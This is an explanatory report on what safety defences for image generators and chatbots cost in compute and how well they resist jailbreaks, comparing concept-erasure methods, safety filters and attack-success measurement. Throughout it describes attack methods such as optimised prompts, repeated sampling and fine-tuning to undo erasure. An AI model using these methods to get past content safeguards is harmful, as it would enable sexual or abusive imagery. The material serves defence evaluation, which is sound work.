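# What safety defences for generative models cost, in training and at inference, and whether more compute makes them more secure

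## The kinds of defence, and how cost and security are measured

Image generators and chatbots can produce material that their developers want to prevent, from sexual images to instructions for weapons. Developers can make this harder in two broad ways. They can change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its outputs, before anyone uses the model. They can also leave the weights alone and add a check or correction each time the model runs. Changing the weights uses computing power once, while a check or correction uses it on every request. The questions are how much computing power the main defences use, how often attacks still get past them, and whether the defences that use more are safer.

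A defence that takes more training may not be more secure. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, tested defences meant to stop Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly downloadable image generator, from producing nudity. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against freshly generated attacks, needed about 15 hours of training. TEA, their own method, which retrains only the part of the model that processes the prompt, needed about 5 seconds. Across three published collections of attack prompts, the undefended model produced nudity in 92.58% of cases on average, the AdvUnlearn model in 1.38% and the TEA model in 1.14%. AdvUnlearn took about ten thousand times as long to train but showed no advantage on this test. The strength of this evidence depends on what the two training times include and on what an attack success rate of about 1% means.

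### What happens between prompt and output

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion has three parts, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025). A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of numerical vectors, called an embedding. A denoising network works on a compressed version of the image, which starts as random noise. At each step, the network uses the embedding to predict which part of the current state is noise, and a little of that noise is removed. A decoder then expands the final state into the full image. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 50 steps per image in its tests of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of movement instead of the noise, but they also start from noise and apply a learned update repeatedly.

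The prompt gets its grip on the picture through guidance. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + α × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

When α is above 1, the formula amplifies the prompt's contribution. Developers can use the same method for safety by adding a term that pushes the picture away from a forbidden subject. A third prediction would increase the computation in each step by about half. That fits the roughly 1.5-times slowdown that Farashah and colleagues list for Safe Latent Diffusion, a defence of this type.

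A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Each further token takes more computation, so a defence that makes the model reason at length before it answers raises the cost of every request.

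A jailbreak is an altered request, or an altered setting, that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. With a language model, for example, an attacker might add a line telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", or rewrite the request in a computer encoding (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). Image systems often have one filter on the prompt and another on the finished picture. For these systems, *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the first filter, the picture passes the second, the picture is harmful, and it matches what the attacker originally wanted. In its tests, two of the attacks got roughly half or more of their prompts past both filters, but at most 8.25% of their prompts met all four conditions on any model.

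### Sorting defences by when the cost falls

Much of the research on image models concerns concept erasure, which means changing a generator so that it no longer produces a given subject, style or person. The broader term, also used for language models, is unlearning. Kim and Qi sort erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form edits and inference-time interventions, and these categories are also useful for comparing costs.

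A training-based defence changes the weights by further training. For an image model, this typically means adjusting the denoising network until a prompt with "Van Gogh" leads to the same noise predictions as a prompt with "artist". In adversarial training, as Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the developer searches for an input that still brings the erased concept back, trains the model against that input, and then searches again on the new model. The search takes a lot of compute because each step runs the denoising network. When they timed AdvUnlearn, one such method, the search took 950 of the 1,170 minutes.

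A closed-form edit also changes the weights, but by solving an equation. Certain layers of the denoising network use matrices to bring the prompt's content into the picture. If W₀ is such a matrix, the developer looks for a new matrix W that makes

‖W × (embedding of the forbidden concept) − W₀ × (embedding of a harmless one)‖²

as small as possible, usually with further terms that hold unrelated concepts in place. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so no training run is necessary. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a well-known method of this kind, takes about 2 seconds.

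An inference-time defence acts while the model handles a request. It can reject or rewrite the prompt, edit the embedding, alter the guidance or inspect the finished output. For language models, such defences include filters on the question and the answer, and extra reasoning before the model answers.

The term "training-free" doesn't make clear when a defence uses compute. Farashah and colleagues apply it both to UCE and to SAFREE, which edits the embedding at each request. UCE rewrites the weights and needs no extra compute afterwards, whereas SAFREE leaves the weights unchanged and makes every image take about half as long again. *SAFREE* (2024) is clearer because it has separate columns for "training-free" and "no weights modification", but it lists RECE among the training-based methods, while Kim and Qi classify it as a closed-form edit. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes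 UCE more carefully as a closed-form update "without gradient training". Closed-form edits belong with the defences that use extra compute only once, because the timing is what matters when comparing compute.

Some defences take time to prepare and also slow down generation. GLoCE and SPM, for example, attach small extra modules to the denoising network. Farashah and colleagues report that GLoCE takes about 120 seconds to prepare and makes generation take 1.2 times as long as normal, while SPM takes 1.2 hours to prepare and makes generation take 1.05 times as long.

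The safety classifier is the most common defence that developers train once but must run on every request, which makes it an inference-time defence. The time it adds varies widely. Jin and colleagues measured 1 millisecond for a list of forbidden words, 17 to 31 milliseconds for small text classifiers, and 1.4 seconds for Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to judge prompts. Image checkers took between 0.14 seconds and 12.6 seconds. The slowest was LlavaGuard, which reads both images and text.

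### Measuring cost

Training time is usually wall-clock time on a stated processor, but papers differ in what they include. *VisualErase* (2026) is unusually exact. It starts timing when the program loads the model and stops when the final weights have been written, leaving out data preparation and evaluation. On that basis STEREO, another adversarial method, took 30 minutes on one Nvidia H100, and generating its training images took a further 11.8 minutes. Yin and colleagues give 40 minutes for STEREO and 19.5 hours for AdvUnlearn, which the TEA comparison puts at 15 hours. A difference of a third between two defences from different papers therefore means little. TEA's 5 seconds cover only the training run and leave out the time a language model took to write its 250 pairs of training prompts, but the gap between 5 seconds and AdvUnlearn's 15 hours is far too large to come from differences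 in what was timed.

The simplest measure of recurring cost is the latency multiplier, the time a defended model takes per output divided by the time the undefended model takes on the same machine. A time alone is harder to compare across studies. *SAFREE* reports 9.85 seconds per image, but a reader cannot tell how much of that is due to the defence without the undefended time.

Compute overhead is the extra computation a defence adds per request, as a percentage of what the undefended model uses. It can differ a lot from the added delay. A prompt filter that runs alongside the model adds computation but may add no delay, while one that must finish before generation starts adds both. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, add very little computation because the model computes those activations anyway.

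Memory is the cost that papers report least often. *SuMa* (2025) reports it alongside training time and finds that its method needs about as much of both as STEREO. Farashah and colleagues note that DES, which trains in about 90 seconds, has to load a large table of embeddings to do so. At inference, any separate guard model also takes up server memory for as long as the service is running.

### Measuring security and damage

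The usual measure of security is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output. It depends on the attacker, the prompts and the judge as well as on the defence. The judge, which decides whether the output was forbidden, is normally another program.

Programs that judge pictures can give very different results, as Farashah and colleagues found with FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator. They ran two such programs on the pictures that the undefended model had produced for a set of attack prompts called MMA. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, flagged 67.9% of them. LlavaGuard, which rates a picture against a written safety policy, flagged 11.5% as sexual. The two programs also ranked the attacks differently. MMA did better than another set, P4D, by NudeNet's count (67.9% against 58.7%) but worse by LlavaGuard's (11.5% against 20.7%).

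Farashah and colleagues consider LlavaGuard the better judge for FLUX because, in the pictures they inspected from the defended model, NudeNet had flagged clothed people for bare shoulders or midriffs. But LlavaGuard makes the opposite mistake of missing harmful pictures. When Jin and colleagues tested a version of it on human-labelled pictures covering many kinds of harm, it caught only 45% of the harmful ones. The true rate for the FLUX pictures probably lies between the NudeNet and LlavaGuard figures.

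A judge's errors can also create a difference between defences where none exists. If the true success rate is α, the rate that an experimenter should expect to measure is

expected ASR = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected attack success rate (ASR) is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

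The number of tries matters just as much. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, in which one attack on a language model scored 89% using the best of 392 answers per request, and another scored 31% using one answer per request. In their own experiment, they sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with a reputation for refusing, 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

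ASRs also depend on the prompts used. I2P, a standard collection of 4,703 prompts written by real users, is supposed to contain requests for inappropriate pictures, but human annotators working with Jin and colleagues found 36.3% of them harmless or irrelevant to safety. A low ASR on those prompts is not evidence that a defence works. Baselines can differ even on the same named set. Undefended Stable Diffusion v1.4 has an ASR of 93.2% on MMA prompts in the TEA comparison and 79.0% in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Comparing ASRs from different experiments therefore requires great caution.

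A defence can also reach a low ASR by ruining the model. Yin and colleagues did this deliberately by switching off either of two terms that kept their method's damage from spreading. Attack success fell to zero, but the model no longer made coherent pictures. Two measures detect this loss of quality. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better. In the ruined models, FID rose from 15 to about 90 and the CLIP score fell from 29 to about 16.

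FID depends on the reference pictures and on how many pictures the tester generates, so it needs the same care as ASR. The TEA model, for example, has an FID of 13.96 on 5,000 pictures and 46.50 on 1,000. Both measures are averages over ordinary captions, so they can miss damage to particular concepts. Kim and Qi give the example of removing Van Gogh's style from a model and unintentionally changing how it renders other Impressionists' styles.

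In systems that can refuse requests, the corresponding harm is over-refusal, where the defence blocks or spoils harmless requests. For a filter, the measure is the share of harmless prompts it blocks. That figure and the share of harmful prompts it catches are each of little use alone. When Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a prompt filter, it caught 91% of harmful prompts but also blocked 55% of harmless ones. Microsoft's Azure text filter blocked only 0.2% of harmless prompts but caught 32% of harmful ones.

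### What the attacker can do

A black-box attacker can only send requests and look at the results. A white-box attacker can also read the model's weights, and can therefore calculate which changes to a prompt will move the output closer to the forbidden content. Which attacker a defence faces depends largely on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers with all its filters in place. Users can run an open-weight model wherever they like and, as Zheng and colleagues point out, can delete its filters and safety guidance. Only changes to the weights remain after download, and the user may be able to undo those by retraining the model. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Farashah and colleagues test retraining, so their results for open models cover only attackers who choose the prompt.

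Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is a fixed set of prompts made without reference to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence. The 1.38% and 1.14% for AdvUnlearn and TEA come from static sets, so they measure how the two models handle known prompts but not how either would fare against a determined attacker.

Five attacks on image models recur in the literature. The table classifies their access as Kim and Qi do, by whether an attack needs the diffusion model's internals.

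| Attack | Access it assumes |
|---|---|
| MMA (MMA-Diffusion) | A text encoder that stands in for the target's; no access to the denoising network |
| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder; no access to the denoising network |
| P4D (Prompting4Debugging) | The internals of the diffusion model |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (also UnlearnDiff or UD) | The internals of the defended model |
| CCE (Circumventing Concept Erasure) | The internals of the defended model, and the ability to feed it an embedding in place of ordinary words |

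The labels "black-box" and "white-box" describe how an attacker finds the prompts, but papers often use the prompts differently afterwards. Farashah and colleagues run ready-made MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompts as black-box tests, then run white-box versions of MMA and Ring-A-Bell. Jin and colleagues class both MMA and Ring-A-Bell as white-box. A reader therefore cannot tell from an attack's name alone whether the attacker had seen the defence.

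## The arithmetic of cost for the defender and the attacker

Whether 15 hours of training costs more than a few extra seconds per image depends on how many images people ask for. If T is the one-time cost of a defence, d the extra cost it adds to each request and n the number of requests, the total cost is

C = T + n·d

A purely training-based defence has d = 0 and costs T however busy the model is. A purely inference-time defence has T = 0 and costs n·d. The two totals are equal when T = n·d, which gives the break-even volume

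n* = T/d

Beyond n* requests, training is cheaper. This compares costs only, so it settles the choice between two defences only if they protect equally well.

SAFREE takes 9.85 seconds per image, and Farashah and colleagues report a 1.5-fold slowdown, so an undefended image takes about 6.6 seconds and the defence adds about 3.3. SAFREE's total added time exceeds AdvUnlearn's 15 hours (54,000 seconds) of training after about 16,000 images. It exceeds the 0.7 hours needed by ESD, an early fine-tuning method, after about 770 images, and TEA's 5 seconds on the second image. Over a million images, SAFREE would use about 910 more hours of processor time than an undefended model.

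These figures combine times from different papers and different processors. *SAFREE* offers a more consistent comparison in its efficiency table, which times several defences on one Nvidia A6000 at 100 steps per image. ESD trained for about 4,500 seconds and then took 6.78 seconds per image. SAFREE took 3.07 seconds longer per image, close to the estimate of 3.3, so ESD makes up its training time after about 1,470 images. This is nearly twice the earlier figure of 770, mostly because ESD took 75 minutes to train in this test instead of 42.

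Published training times for AdvUnlearn differ even more. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) lists 147 minutes, a figure from an earlier paper, compared with the 15 and 19.5 hours already mentioned. At 3.3 extra seconds per image, AdvUnlearn's break-even volume could be anywhere from 2,700 to 21,000 images.

Estimates of the added time per image are no more consistent. *CGCE* (2025) also used an A6000, but with 50 steps per image, and found that SAFREE added only 1.29 seconds. At that rate, ESD would break even after about 3,500 images. For the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), *CGCE* reports a slowdown of 3% and *SAFREE* one of 45%, while the comparison in *PromptSafe* (2025) implies that versions of SLD take 3.9 times as long as the undefended model. A break-even volume from the literature is therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. That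 is enough for many decisions, since a service with a thousand users who each make 20 images a day would pass even the 21,000-image break-even point on its second day.

Many defences have both kinds of cost. For two defences A and B, where A takes longer to prepare and B costs more per request, the formula becomes

n* = (T_A − T_B) / (d_B − d_A)

CGCE, for instance, trains a small classifier for 440 seconds and then takes 2.76 seconds per image, against 2.73 for ESD. ESD takes longer to train, but its total time would fall below CGCE's after about 135,000 images. However, in the same table RECE, a closed-form edit that should add no computation at inference, took 2.78 seconds, so a difference of 0.03 seconds is within the timing error. When the difference per image is this small, compute time is a poor reason to prefer either defence.

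### What moves the break-even point

The worked example assumes that the developer removes one concept from one model and never modifies the model again. If every concept needs its own run, T grows with the number of concepts. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) timed six methods on the same hardware in *HOSE*, and they timed the preparation that many concepts can share separately from the work each concept needs. The totals below are calculated from their figures, assuming the developer removes concepts one at a time.

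| Method | Preparation, once | Time per concept | Total for 1 concept | Total for 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD (fine-tuning) | none | 213 min | 3.6 h | 355 h |
| ESD (fine-tuning) | none | 197 min | 3.3 h | 328 h |
| RECE (closed-form edit) | none | 3 min | 3 min | 5 h |
| UCE (closed-form edit) | none | 42 s | 42 s | 1.2 h |
| SPEED (model editing) | 180 min | 20 s | 3.0 h | 3.6 h |
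| HOSE (closed-form edit) | 183 min | 5 s | 3.1 h | 3.2 h |

Wei and colleagues compare HOSE's 5 seconds per concept with fine-tuning methods that take "up to 193 minutes", though their own table lists times up to 213 minutes. The comparison is fair for a developer with a long list of concepts, but for a single concept HOSE takes about as long as ESD once preparation is included. HOSE would need about 300 concepts to match UCE's total time. Other papers report 1 or 2 seconds for UCE, and unless HOSE also ran faster on their hardware, its total time would always be longer.

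Wójcik and colleagues instead train one network that produces the weight changes for each prompt on demand. Training takes 148 minutes whether the list has one concept or a hundred, while a hundred separate ESD runs, at the 41 minutes they list for each, would take 69 hours. But every image then takes 5.8% longer to generate (2.69 seconds instead of 2.54), so after roughly 1.6 million images the separate runs would have taken less time overall. TEA can also remove several concepts in one run, but quality suffers. When Farashah and colleagues went from erasing one celebrity to erasing ten, a recognition program's accuracy on the celebrities they meant to keep fell from 89.7% to 82.6%.

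Models and rules also change, and a developer who has to repeat the training after each change should compare n* with the number of requests between changes, not with the total over the service's life. The work each change requires depends on what can be reused. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026), which tested removing nudity, building pairs of unsafe and safe pictures took about 83 minutes and the erasure itself took 24 minutes. A new concept needs both stages, while a repeat on the same concept needs only the second.

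Sometimes a defence can be moved to a new model without retraining, but it protects that model less. Farashah and colleagues took text encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and used them in FLUX.1-dev, which has encoders of the same design. The average ASR on FLUX fell from 66% to 25% by NudeNet's count, including false alarms, compared with 7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Switching to a faster generator can weaken a defence even more. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) found that popular erasure methods were much less effective on every model it tested that generates an image in only a few steps. A developer who switches to such a model to save compute may have to pay for a new defence.

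A defence can require far more one-time computation than a fine-tuning run. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied concept filtering, which removes pictures of a subject from the training data before training. To find pictures of children among 34 million images, they ran eight Nvidia A100 processors for nine days. That is 1,728 processor-hours, equal to the time SAFREE adds over about 1.9 million images, and it doesn't include training the model from scratch.

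T and d do not include the cost of the memory that a separate checker occupies. This cost grows with hours of service, not with the number of requests. The image-labelling model that Creţu and colleagues used needs 17 GB of GPU memory, a large part of what many cards have.

The other is delay, which users notice even when the compute is cheap. *PromptSafe* reports 0.58 seconds per image for undefended Stable Diffusion v1.4 on its hardware, and its comparison implies about 6.3 seconds with SafeGuider, a defence that scores the prompt word by word and then refines its embedding. The method in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) needs no training, but it runs the denoising network twice at each step, which should roughly double the generation time.

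### How many attempts an attacker needs

An attacker has costs too, and what a defence buys is an increase in them. Solving the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − r)^n, gives the number of independent attempts, Q, that an attacker with a chance r per attempt needs for an overall chance of success α:

Q = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r), rounded up

For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs 5 attempts when r is 50%, 14 when it is 20% and 299 when it is 1%. A defence that cuts r from 50% to 20% looks impressive in a results table but adds only nine attempts. For small r, the number of attempts, Q, is close to 3/r, so each tenfold cut in r makes the attack about ten times as long. Even so, generating 299 images at 6.8 seconds each takes only 34 minutes.

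Creţu and colleagues turn this into a condition for calling a model secure against a given attacker:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time the attacker spends adapting the model, for example by fine-tuning it, and is zero for someone who only sends prompts. t₂ is the time it takes to generate one image and check whether it is what the attacker wanted. The developer chooses t_max, the minimum time an attack should take, for example 20 years.

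This standard is severe, even if t₂ is 10 seconds and the attacker only sends prompts. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so Q must be at least 63 million, and r can be no higher than about 1 in 21 million. A benchmark of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts can't confirm such a rate. A tester who sees no successes in N independent attempts can be 95% confident only that r is below about 3/N, so the test would need 63 million failed attempts, as many as the attack itself. The condition also assumes that the attacker has one machine, but someone who rents a hundred can divide the query time by a hundred.

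The two terms call for different defences. The developer of a hosted model can keep t₁ out of reach by not letting users retrain it, and should then try to make Q very large. An attacker can adapt an open-weight model, so Creţu and colleagues argue that adaptation should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Adapting current models takes far less. In their tests, which used a harmless stand-in for the forbidden subject, fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one processor and personalising the model to a particular person took 36.

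### Why a benchmark's success rate is not r

The formula for Q assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Creţu and colleagues nearly meet these assumptions by drawing a new prompt and new starting noise for every attempt. Real attackers often repeat one prompt, and some prompts are more likely to succeed than others. An ASR of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try, or that one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who repeats a prompt that never works will still fail after 299 tries. When success rates vary between prompts, repeating a randomly chosen prompt is less likely to produce at least one success than the formula predicts from the average rate.

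Other departures favour the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, so r can rise. They also share what they find, so a prompt that took one person 299 tries to discover may work on the next person's first try. On a hosted service, the developer can counter this by limiting requests, closing accounts or blocking a prompt once it becomes known. These measures cap n without changing r and use hardly any compute.

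Even with independent attempts, a benchmark would measure r only if its prompts and judge matched the attacker's. An attacker may want a realistic picture of a particular scene, while a benchmark may count any picture in which a detector finds nudity, so the ASR can overstate r. It can also badly understate r if the prompts are weak. After erasing ten celebrities with ESD, Farashah and colleagues recovered them in 16% of cases with Ring-A-Bell and 92% with UnlearnDiffAtk, both with access to the weights. If these rates are used as values of r, the attacker needs 18 attempts with Ring-A-Bell and 2 with UnlearnDiffAtk. But each UnlearnDiffAtk attempt includes a search for the right prompt, so it takes much longer than the few seconds needed to generate one image.

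### Attacker cost per unit of defender cost

Compute spent on defence is worth what it adds to the cost of an attack, so the quantity to compare is

(attacker's cost with the defence − attacker's cost without it) / defender's cost

The average ASRs that Farashah and colleagues report for nudity can stand in for r to show the scale, with the reservations above. At those rates, an attacker needs 2 attempts for a 95% chance of success against the undefended model, 216 against AdvUnlearn and 262 against TEA. At 6.6 seconds per image, AdvUnlearn, which takes 15 hours to train, adds about 23 minutes to the attack, and TEA, which takes 5 seconds, adds about 28 minutes. Every attacker who has to find a prompt alone faces the same delay, so the total delay from training a defence once grows with the number of such attackers.

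An inference-time defence has the opposite problem, because it also adds processing time to harmless requests. SAFREE's average ASR in the same comparison was 56%, so an attacker needs 4 attempts instead of 2. Each attempt also takes longer, and the whole attack takes about 26 seconds more. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the service processes 40,000 requests for those 4 attempts, and the defence adds about 36 hours of processor time. A stronger defence that took the same time would improve the ratio of the defender's extra time to the attacker's, and so would a quick first check that sends only suspicious requests to a slower one.

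The attacker's side of this ratio has to be the time taken by the fastest attack available. If the 16 minutes of fine-tuning that Creţu and colleagues needed were also enough to undo AdvUnlearn or TEA, anyone with the weights would fine-tune the model instead of spending 23 or 28 minutes on prompts. Further training against prompts would then not make an attack on an open-weight model take any longer.

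## Published comparisons for image and video generators

Most published tests of image defences assume an attacker who writes prompts but does not change the model's weights. These tests include enough comparisons to check whether defences that use more compute also stop more attacks. Much of the difference in compute comes from how often each defence runs the denoising network.

### Changing the denoising network

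ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) is a common starting point for other methods, including the one that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, propose. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Given a half-finished picture, the frozen copy makes one prediction with the forbidden prompt and one with no prompt. The second copy learns to answer the forbidden prompt with

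target = prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with forbidden prompt − prediction without prompt)

The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt moves the picture. Ordinary guidance adds that direction, but ESD subtracts it, so after training the word "nudity" moves pictures away from nudity. The loss is the squared distance between the second copy's prediction and the target. ESD needs no photographs because the frozen copy supplies the targets, but each training step runs the denoising network several times. The loss covers only the words the developer chose, so a prompt that describes the same picture in other words may still produce it.

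UCE replaces the training loop with the least-squares problem described earlier. Its solution is easiest to read for a single concept. Let c be the embedding of the forbidden concept, a the embedding of a harmless one and W₀ the original matrix, and add a penalty λ‖W − W₀‖² on any change. The edited matrix W then treats an arbitrary embedding x as follows:

W x = W₀ [ x + (a − c) × (c · x) / (‖c‖² + λ) ]

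The product c · x measures how much x overlaps with the forbidden concept. If x is the forbidden concept and λ is small, the result is close to W₀a, so the network receives the harmless concept instead. If x doesn't overlap with c, nothing changes, which protects unrelated prompts. But an odd string of tokens can lead to nudity without overlapping much with c, and the edit then changes little. The full method handles several concepts at once, but the correction is still linear. Farashah and colleagues found that UCE cut the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 98.1% to 21.5%, but that of MMA prompts only from 93.2% to 75.5%. UCE takes seconds because it never runs the denoising network.

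SPM adds trained modules to the denoising network and scales them for each request by how close the prompt is in meaning to the erased concept. GLoCE gives each erased concept a module with a gate that opens only when features of the image being generated resemble that concept.

### Changing the text encoder

AdvUnlearn puts one optimisation inside another. The inner loop plays the attacker. It puts an artificial token in front of the forbidden prompt and adjusts that token in 30 gradient steps, so as to make

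‖current model's prediction for the altered prompt − original model's prediction for the forbidden prompt‖²

as small as possible. A small value means that the altered prompt brings the erased concept back. The outer loop then changes the weights to reduce

ESD loss on the altered prompt + γ × average of ‖current prediction − original prediction‖² over harmless prompts

The harmless prompts come from a retain set of 243 captions such as "a photo of" some object, from which a language model has removed anything related to the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues run the outer loop 1,000 times, so the search alone takes 30,000 gradient steps through the denoising network. A full run takes about 22 hours at the 78.57 seconds per iteration they measured on an Nvidia A6000. A version with a one-step search is several times faster but somewhat less robust.

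Their results also depend heavily on which part of the model the developer trains. They used UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that adapts to each defended model.

| Version | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | denoising network | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial search | denoising network | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn (search and retain set) | denoising network | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn (search and retain set) | text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |
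| ESD | text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |

In the denoising network, adding the retain set restored image quality but lost most of the security gained from the search. Moving the same procedure to the text encoder cut the ASR by two thirds. Plain ESD on the text encoder, which uses no search, had the lowest ASR of all, but its FID of 59 means it badly damaged ordinary pictures. The five results do not include a text encoder trained with the retain set and no search, so they cannot show how much the compute-heavy search contributes there. The closest substitutes for that missing result are TEA and DES, which both train the text encoder without searching for attacks.

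TEA starts from 250 pairs of prompts that differ in the forbidden content, such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A discriminator, which is a small two-layer network, looks at the encoder's vector for each token and estimates the probability D that it came from a forbidden prompt. The discriminator trains to get this right while the encoder trains to fool it, with the loss

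0.5 × average of −log(1 − D) over forbidden prompts + 1.0 × average of (1 − cosine similarity of new and original vectors) over safe prompts

The first term falls when forbidden prompts start to look safe to the discriminator. The second keeps the safe prompts where they were. Farashah and colleagues justify the design with a bound:

chance of nudity on forbidden prompts ≤ chance of nudity on safe prompts + d/2

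Here d measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two groups of embeddings. If no classifier can tell them apart, the image network cannot either, so it must treat both alike. The bound is an average over forbidden prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a single prompt that an attacker has optimised to be an exception.

TEA has to align every token because the encoder mixes information between words, so the encoding of "woman" in a forbidden prompt also contains information about the word before it. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the forbidden words, the average ASR rose from 1.1% to 11.8%. TEA trains for 16 steps (two passes through 250 pairs in batches of 32), and none of them runs the denoising network. This accounts for most of the gap between TEA's 5 seconds and AdvUnlearn's 15 hours.

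*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung) introduced DES, which moves embeddings to fixed targets instead of using adversarial training. For each unsafe prompt, DES finds the least similar safe prompt, subtracts some of the "nudity" direction from that prompt's embedding, and trains the encoder to map the unsafe prompt to the result. It also trains the encoder to map the word "nudity" to the embedding of an empty prompt.

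### Steering each image

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) extends the guidance formula. In outline, each step computes

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + α × [(prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt) − μ × (prediction with unsafe words − prediction without prompt)]

μ sets how strongly the model steers away from a fixed list of unsafe words. SLD's medium, strong and maximum settings change the strength of the steering but not the number of predictions, so a stronger setting uses no more compute.

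A plain negative prompt uses even less compute. It replaces the empty prompt in the ordinary guidance formula with the unsafe words, so each step still needs only two predictions and generation takes no longer than it would without the defence.

To edit a prompt's embedding, SAFREE first collects the embeddings of phrases such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" as the columns of a matrix C. These columns span a "toxic subspace", and the matrix

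P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector onto it. SAFREE then removes the prompt's tokens one at a time and measures how far the average of the remaining embeddings lies from the subspace:

distance without token i = ‖(I − P) × (average embedding without token i)‖

If the prompt's distance from the toxic subspace without a token is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens, that token was moving the prompt closer to the subspace. SAFREE replaces the token's embedding with (I − P) times the original, which has no component in the toxic subspace. It then projects the result back onto the space spanned by the prompt's embeddings to keep the prompt coherent.

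Two further stages protect picture quality. SAFREE uses the edited embedding for only some of the denoising steps, between 5 and 9 by the published formula, with more steps when the edit changed the prompt more. It also compares the image features under the original and edited prompts and weakens some of the coarse ones. This stage needs features for both prompts and probably accounts for much of the added time. The extra stages add little security. In the tests in *SAFREE*, the full method let through 38% of P4D prompts, the partial versions between 41% and 46%, and the undefended model 99%.

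### Training time and attack success in one comparison

Farashah and colleagues report cost and attack success rate (ASR) for nine defences on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives the average ASR over the static MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D sets, which was 92.6% for the undefended model.

| Method | One-time cost | Latency multiplier | Average ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD (strong) | 0 | 1.5 | 82.3% | 13.5 |
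| SAFREE | 0 | 1.5 | 55.6% | 11.0 |
| UCE | 2 s | 1 | 43.4% | 11.8 |
| TEA | 5 s | 1 | 1.1% | 14.0 |
| DES | 90 s | 1 | 1.2% | 14.1 |
| GLoCE | 120 s | 1.2 | 3.1% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 0.7 h | 1 | 32.6% | 12.0 |
| SPM | 1.2 h | 1.05 | 82.8% | 5.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 15 h | 1 | 1.4% | 14.4 |

The two methods with the largest slowdown are among the three least secure. Among the rest, SPM took more than an hour to train and stopped hardly any attacks, while TEA and DES took a minute and a half or less to train and were as secure as AdvUnlearn.

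Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It compares each method's rank by training time with its rank by ASR. If D is the difference between the two ranks and n the number of methods, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of +1 would mean that longer training always went with more successful attacks, and −1 that it always went with fewer. For the seven methods with a non-zero training time, the squared rank differences add up to 44, so ρ = 1 − 264/336 = +0.21. Over all nine, with SLD and SAFREE tied at zero, it is −0.21. Neither is significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level, which would require a correlation of about 0.79 with seven methods or 0.70 with nine. Leaving out AdvUnlearn alone raises ρ for the seven to +0.43. The table therefore gives no sign that longer training improves security, but it has too few methods to rule out a moderate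 effect.

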